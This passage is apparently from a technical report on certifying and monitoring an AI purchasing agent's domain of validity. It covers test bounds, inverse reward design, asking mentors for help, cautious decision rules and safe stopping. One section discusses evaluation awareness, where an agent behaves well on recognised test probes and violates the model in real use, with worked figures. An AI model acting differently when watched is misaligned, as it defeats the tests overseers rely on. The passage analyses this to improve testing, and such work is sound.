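The 59-probe bound is an average-case guarantee because it limits the violation rate over one declared distribution of orders. The results on abstention and batch tests are worst-case with respect to the distribution, since they hold for any distribution of deployed inputs, but they limit only the average error over those inputs. If a test certifies an error of 5 percent for 1,000 orders, about 50 predictions may be wrong, and these might all concern the most expensive orders.

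A bound on the average error can't establish that the whole declared domain lies inside the domain of validity. If the declared domain is small and finite, a developer can establish this by testing every context. Otherwise, the developer needs a proof about the network's behaviour or an assumption that links untested contexts to tested ones.

### From classifiers to agents

To apply these results to an agent, let the input *x* be a context, the label *f*(*x*) the agent's choice, and *h*(*x*) the choice that the expected-utility model predicts. Then err_*Q* is the share of deployed orders for which the developer relies on a prediction and the agent chooses something else. Accepting a batch would certify, before anyone has seen the agent's choices in those orders, that the model predicts them.

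Expected-utility models fit this framework surprisingly well. Suppose option *L* gives outcome *o*ₖ the probability *p*ₖ, and option *M* gives it *q*ₖ. The difference in expected utility is

$$EU(L)-EU(M)=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,u(o_k)$$

The model predicts *L* whenever this is positive. The rule is linear and passes through the origin. Its features are the differences in probability and its weights are the utilities, so it belongs to the family with the fastest method in the table. The developer also chooses the probes, and so can give them a suitable distribution. But if the real orders look very different from those probes, the test may reject them.

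The agent's choices may not follow such a simple rule, since a neural network may also respond to list position or wording. Klivans and colleagues allow for imperfect fits through a quantity *λ*, the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the family can achieve. Acceptance then certifies an error of at most *ε* plus a constant multiple of *λ*, and no method can remove the dependence on *λ*. Suppose an agent follows the model in every test but departs from it in 30 percent of orders after deployment. *λ* could then be as high as 0.3, which would make the certificate useless. The developer can't calculate *λ* from unlabelled orders, because its value depends on choices the agent has yet to make.

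The basic guarantees also require the same rule to produce the labels in training and deployment, a limit that Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. An update that changes the agent's choices breaks this requirement, but a batch test will accept the familiar-looking orders and certify predictions that are now wrong. An agent that samples its answers also breaks the requirement, because it has no fixed rule.

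The standard results also assume that inputs are drawn independently, but an agent's purchase can affect its next order, and its memory of a conversation can affect how it chooses. The adversarial version of the abstention result allows deployed inputs to depend on one another, but it still requires independent training examples, and an input's correct label must not depend on what came before it. A developer could restore independence by treating a whole session as one input, but this would leave far fewer examples and require a much more complicated rule.

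### When the agent recognises the test

All tests with probes assume that the agent treats a probe like a real decision. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can tell they are being evaluated, describes two ways this assumption can fail. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

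Current models carry information about whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of six models to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, the classifier's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, so given a random prompt of each kind, it scores the evaluation prompt higher more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The result doesn't establish that the models use this information when they make choices. The classifiers might also have succeeded by detecting differences in style between the two sets of prompts, but an agent could respond to the same differences without any explicit idea of being tested.

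Even imperfect recognition can undermine a test. Suppose a purchasing agent never violates the model when it recognises a probe and violates it 20 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90 percent of probes, its measured violation rate is 2 percent, and it has about a 30 percent chance of passing 59 probes without a violation. If it recognises every probe, it will pass no matter how many are used.

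A developer can train a classifier to measure how easily probes can be told apart from real orders. Suppose the classifier flags 70 percent of probes and 40 percent of real orders. An agent that violated the model on exactly the unflagged orders would have a violation rate of 30 percent in tests and 60 percent in real use. If no classifier could separate the two at all, the rates would have to be equal. But failing to find such a classifier is only weak evidence that none exists, because the agent may respond to cues that the developer's classifier missed.

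Replaying recorded orders as probes removes many of these cues if the interface looks the same as in real use. Scoring the agent's real purchases requires no disguised test, but it reveals a violation only after the agent has spent the money.

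## What should an agent do outside its domain?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the developer can no longer count on the expected-utility model to predict the agent's next choice, so the developer has to decide beforehand what the agent should do. The agent could treat its utility function as uncertain, ask someone for help, switch to a more cautious decision rule, or stop.

### A utility function as evidence

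Designers usually write a reward or utility function with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. That evidence is less reliable in situations the designer did not consider.

In their example, Alice builds a robot to navigate lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the function may drive straight through lava.

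Alice's written function is the proxy reward, and the function that captures what she wants is the true reward. The robot works backwards from the proxy:

1. Work out which routes the robot would take in the training environment if it maximised the proxy.
2. Pick a candidate for the true reward and use it to score those routes.
3. Compare the score with what other proxies would have achieved. If the proxy does well, a designer with these wishes could easily have written it.
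4. Repeat this for many candidates, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is.

In the paper, a reward is a weighted sum of a route's features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. If *w̃* stands for the proxy's weights and *w* for the candidate's, the probability that the designer would write the proxy is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E[\,w \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\right)$$

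Here *φ*(*ξ*) lists the features of the route *ξ* that the robot takes in training under the proxy, and *β* measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The training environment contains no lava, so a candidate that punishes lava heavily and one that rewards it give Alice's proxy the same score. The proxy therefore leaves the robot's initial beliefs about lava unchanged.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses. A short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, while a long route crosses six squares of dirt. If the robot thinks the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, the short route has an expected reward of −2 and the long one −6, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava.

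Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst. It draws a sample of candidates *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on from its beliefs, and chooses

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

In the example, the worst case is −12 for the short route and −6 for the long one, so the robot takes the long one. Taking the worst candidate separately at each step of the route gave better results, because a small sample may not contain one candidate that is pessimistic about every type of terrain.

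A worst-case plan also needs a common reference point for the candidate reward functions. Each function's zero point is arbitrary, but adding 100 points to one candidate can change which candidate counts as the worst. If every candidate assigns the starting position a value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Of the solutions the researchers tested, assigning a value of zero to the average features of the robot's training routes worked best.

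### What happened in Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, was a set of grid maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The researchers measured how often the robot's route touched lava.

In the easier versions, the robot had direct indicators of the terrain. One version added lava to the test maps. In another, two sensors agreed about every square during training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava. The cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method reliably avoided both problems.

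In the harder versions, the robot received only a list of 50 numbers for each square, and no number stood for lava. The paper's method still reduced contact with lava. But all the methods did worse when the designer had based the proxy on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The program could label a lava square as the target because it had no category for lava.

The cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. It also needs at least one candidate reward function that is close to the true one. Suppose a purchasing agent encounters a subscription for the first time. If its candidates put weights only on price and lateness, none penalises a monthly renewal, so planning for the worst candidate won't help. A developer would also have to build worst-case planning into the agent.

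### Asking the designer for more evidence

A proxy reward function shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, but little about how they would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking assistant whose designer dislikes stopovers and overnight flights. In training, the assistant correctly picks a seven-dollar non-stop flight, so she doesn't notice that her reward function has no penalty for overnight flights. The assistant later books an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

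In this method, the designer chooses between reward functions that lead to different, suboptimal flights, such as a six-dollar overnight flight and an eight-dollar daytime flight. If she chooses the second, the assistant learns that she will pay more to avoid flying overnight. In one experiment with simulated answers, as few as five small questions of this kind led to better choices in new environments than the original method did.

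These questions still concerned a single training environment. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) collected environments that the agent met in use, asked questions about them in batches and carried the updated beliefs forward from each batch to the next. The agent planned cautiously until it had learned enough. In gridworld experiments, it adapted quickly to new features. This method suits an agent whose domain will gradually widen, but each batch contains environments the agent has already faced, so its caution has to be enough for the first encounter.

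### Asking for help with a decision

An agent can also ask a mentor what to do in the case at hand, which is practical only if it doesn't have to ask too often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes with a limited number of questions.

At each decision, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so small risks compound. At 99.9 percent per decision, the agent has only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand decisions. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. Plaut and his co-authors want both the regret and the share of decisions at which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

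In general, an agent provably cannot avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks a mentor for help. Suppose an agent faces a million decisions, spread evenly over a thousand kinds of situation, and nothing it learns about one kind applies to another. In each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other causes a catastrophe once in 4,000 times. If the agent asks the mentor 100 questions, it has to guess in at least 900 kinds. It will make about 450,000 mistakes and is practically certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would have caused none.

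The agent can succeed under three further assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. The agent is compared with this mentor, so the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is unsafe.
- The mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. Using the answer from situation *x*′ in situation *x* raises the risk by at most *L* times the distance between them, for some constant *L*.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. Otherwise the proof needs a stricter condition.

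The algorithm gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor questions at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the check keeps the risk from each mistake small.

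Ignoring constants and logarithms, with *n* features and *T* decisions, the upper limit on regret shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the upper limit on questions grows as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). For a million decisions and one feature, the limits are 0.01 and 100,000. With nine features they are about 0.48 and 700,000, so an agent might ask about most of its decisions and still have little assurance of low regret.

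The check also depends on measuring distance well. The algorithm could use a monitor's score of how unfamiliar an input is as its distance, but the agent would then fail to ask whenever the score did not reflect a difference that matters.

### When a mistake limits later choices

The model above compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. But a bad decision can also lead to worse situations, for instance if a purchasing agent signs a five-year contract with an unreliable supplier. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts the agent and the mentor in the same situation and lets each face the situations its own decisions lead to. The agent has to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster.

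They prove that, under similar assumptions, the agent's average loss compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both still approach zero. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, an agent with no help and no other information can only guess.

### Do current agents know when to ask?

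The theorems assume that the agent follows an algorithm that asks at the right times. Language-model agents have to learn when to ask, and they may not realise that they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests them on software and database tasks, each with three to five information gaps that the agent discovers only as it works. Each gap requires its own question.

The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines the share of gaps that the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are useful, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. If a task has four gaps and an agent asks 20 questions, of which four are useful and cover every gap, it scores about 0.33. An agent that asks only three questions, all useful, and misses the fourth gap scores about 0.86. Training agents on a reward based on this score improved both parts, and the agents also completed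 more tasks.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for a harder case, where the agent never interacts with the expert in training but has to decide when to hand over control in environments that have changed. A purchasing agent is in a similar position if its developer tested it alone and then gave it a human supervisor.

### Planning for the worst model

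When nobody is available to answer, the agent could keep making its own decisions using a different rule. A pessimistic agent considers several models of the world, calculates each option's expected utility under every model, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. According to Binmore, this is the most popular rule among economists who allow for more than one set of probabilities.

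The office-equipment declaration excludes offers without a stated delivery risk. Suppose such an offer costs 1,750 dollars, and late delivery is as bad as paying 200 dollars more. The risk of late delivery is 10 percent under one model and 80 percent under another, so the expected cost is 1,770 or 1,910 dollars. A familiar supplier's offer has an expected cost of 1,850 dollars. An expected-utility maximiser that considers both models equally likely takes the new offer, at an average of 1,840 dollars, while a pessimist stays with the familiar supplier because the new offer could have an expected cost of 1,910.

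In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter studied pessimism in a learning agent with a mentor. Their approach uses Bayesian inference over models of the world. Plaut and colleagues point out that such inference needs a starting set of models that includes the true one, or a good approximation, and an environment simple enough for the calculation. Pessimism can't protect an agent from a danger that is missing from every model. If the set includes a model in which every action is disastrous, the agent may have no reason to prefer one action over another.

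### Binmore's rule after a surprise

In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, Binmore (2015) proposed a rule for an agent that has just discovered that its small world is too small. The agent has learned to describe new events but has no probabilities for them. It can use only the probabilities it had already assigned to the old events.

These set limits for a new event *E*. Its lower probability is that of the largest old event that lies entirely inside it, and its upper probability is that of the smallest old event that contains it. The Hurwicz criterion, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, uses a weighted average:

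$$\pi(E) = (1-\alpha)\,\underline{p}(E) + \alpha\,\overline{p}(E)$$

The agent then treats *π*(*E*) as the value of a bet that pays 1 if *E* happens and 0 otherwise. An *α* below 1/2 makes the agent wary of unknown probabilities.

Binmore argues that only *α* = 1/2 is rational here. Suppose an event with a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1/2 determines which of two fair coins the agent tosses. The agent wins on heads, so its chance of winning is 1/2 whichever coin it tosses. With *α* = 0.3, however, the rule would value the bet at only 0.4. In 2017, Binmore nevertheless found a weighted geometric mean of the lower and upper probabilities more attractive, partly because it builds in aversion to unknown probabilities.

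### A choice that separates the rules

Binmore's main example is a blind Martian at a roulette table. At first she hears bets only on low numbers (1 to 18) and high numbers (19 to 36), and gives each group a probability of 1/2. Suppose she then learns about the individual numbers and can choose one of the following bets for the same prize. The table gives the value of each bet if the prize has utility 1:

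| Bet | Pessimism | Expected utility, all numbers equally likely | Hurwicz, *α* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket with a known 5 percent chance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Any number from 1 to 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Number 1 or 19 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A pessimist takes the ticket, because the ball might never land on any of the other numbers. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks all 36 numbers are equally likely bets on 1 to 6. The Hurwicz criterion favours the bet on 1 or 19, because it has an upper probability of 1: the only old event that contains both numbers is the whole wheel. The bet on 1 to 6 has an upper probability of only 1/2, because those numbers all lie in the low group, which has a probability of 1/2.

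Changing the probabilities could not make expected utility agree with the Hurwicz criterion. The criterion ranks every bet on one low and one high number above every bet on six low numbers. But the wheel divides into 18 such pairs, whose probabilities add up to 1, so at least one pair has a probability of 1/18 or less. The low numbers divide into three groups of six, so at least one group has a probability of 1/6 or more.

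Preferring two numbers to six looks foolish to anyone who knows how roulette works, but the Martian doesn't know yet, and Binmore intends his rule as a stopgap until she learns more. The rule requires a list of new events, so it can help a deployed agent only after someone has noticed the surprise and described it. A developer who switches the agent to either cautious rule also needs new tests of whether the agent follows it.

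### Stopping safely

Engineers of automated vehicles have to plan for when a car leaves its operational design domain. The goal, which the standard J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Some systems rely on a human driver to take over on request. More highly automated ones have to reach the minimal risk condition themselves.

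The nearest equivalent for a software agent is to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes an agent without a mentor that can either follow its existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always yields a reward of 0. The policy works well in familiar situations and can yield at most 1, but there is no limit on how much it can lose.

Standard learning algorithms try every action at least once, which could have an infinite expected loss outside the agent's domain. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm tries the agent's policy only within a trusted distance of familiar situations, and stops using it wherever there is evidence of harm. They prove that the algorithm's average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches zero if situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It works best with few features. If every situation is far from familiar, the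 agent has no safe way to find out whether the policy works and should always abstain.

Abstaining is often unsafe once an agent has started a task. A car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane to avoid a crash may cause one. Suppose a purchasing agent is replacing an office's desks. Stopping before it has done anything costs 20 dollars in delays. If it has already sent the old desks away, stopping leaves the staff without desks and costs 300 dollars. If continuing has an expected cost of 100 dollars in either case, the agent should stop before the removal but carry on after it.

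A developer therefore needs to know how much harm stopping would do at each stage, and which stages the agent can reverse. It helps to put checks before any step that can't be undone. In this example, the agent could reserve the new desks with a right to cancel, and arrange the removal only after a person has approved the order.

Handing a task to a person halfway through has its own risks. The person needs time to find out what the agent has already ordered, promised or cancelled, and an offer may expire in the meantime. The agent should leave a record of these actions and keep the task stable until the person is ready.

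### The cost of deferring

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 lie outside its domain. A monitor catches 90 percent of those 200 and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the 9,800 inside it. That gives 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones. About 27 percent of the 670 alarms are correct, because decisions inside the domain are much more common. The monitor also misses 20 decisions, which the agent handles as if they were inside the domain.

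Having a person review every alarm at 5 dollars each costs 3,350 dollars. This pays off if each correct alarm saves more than about 19 dollars on average. But an agent doesn't always choose badly outside its domain. If it would have made a mistake in 30 percent of the 180 correctly flagged cases, the reviewers can prevent at most 54 mistakes, and each prevented mistake must save more than about 62 dollars on average for the reviews to pay off.

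A less sensitive monitor might catch only 70 percent of the outside decisions, with false alarms on 1 percent of the rest. It would raise 238 alarms, 140 of them correct. The more sensitive monitor catches 40 more cases but requires 432 more reviews. Those reviews cost 54 dollars per additional case caught, which is little when a missed case could cost thousands.

The agent can switch to a cautious decision rule after every alarm without any reviewers, but this also changes how it handles 490 ordinary decisions. If it stops after every alarm, it interrupts those 490 tasks. The developer could have the agent stop only when the stakes are high or when the alarm comes from a check that is rarely wrong, such as a program that finds a subscription in the offer.

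If the environment changes so that 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions lie outside the domain, the original monitor raises 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones. About 82 percent of alarms are now correct, but the reviewers have more than three times as many to check as before. If they can handle only 670, the agent needs a rule for the other 1,530, such as holding each order until someone can review it, provided that waiting is safe.
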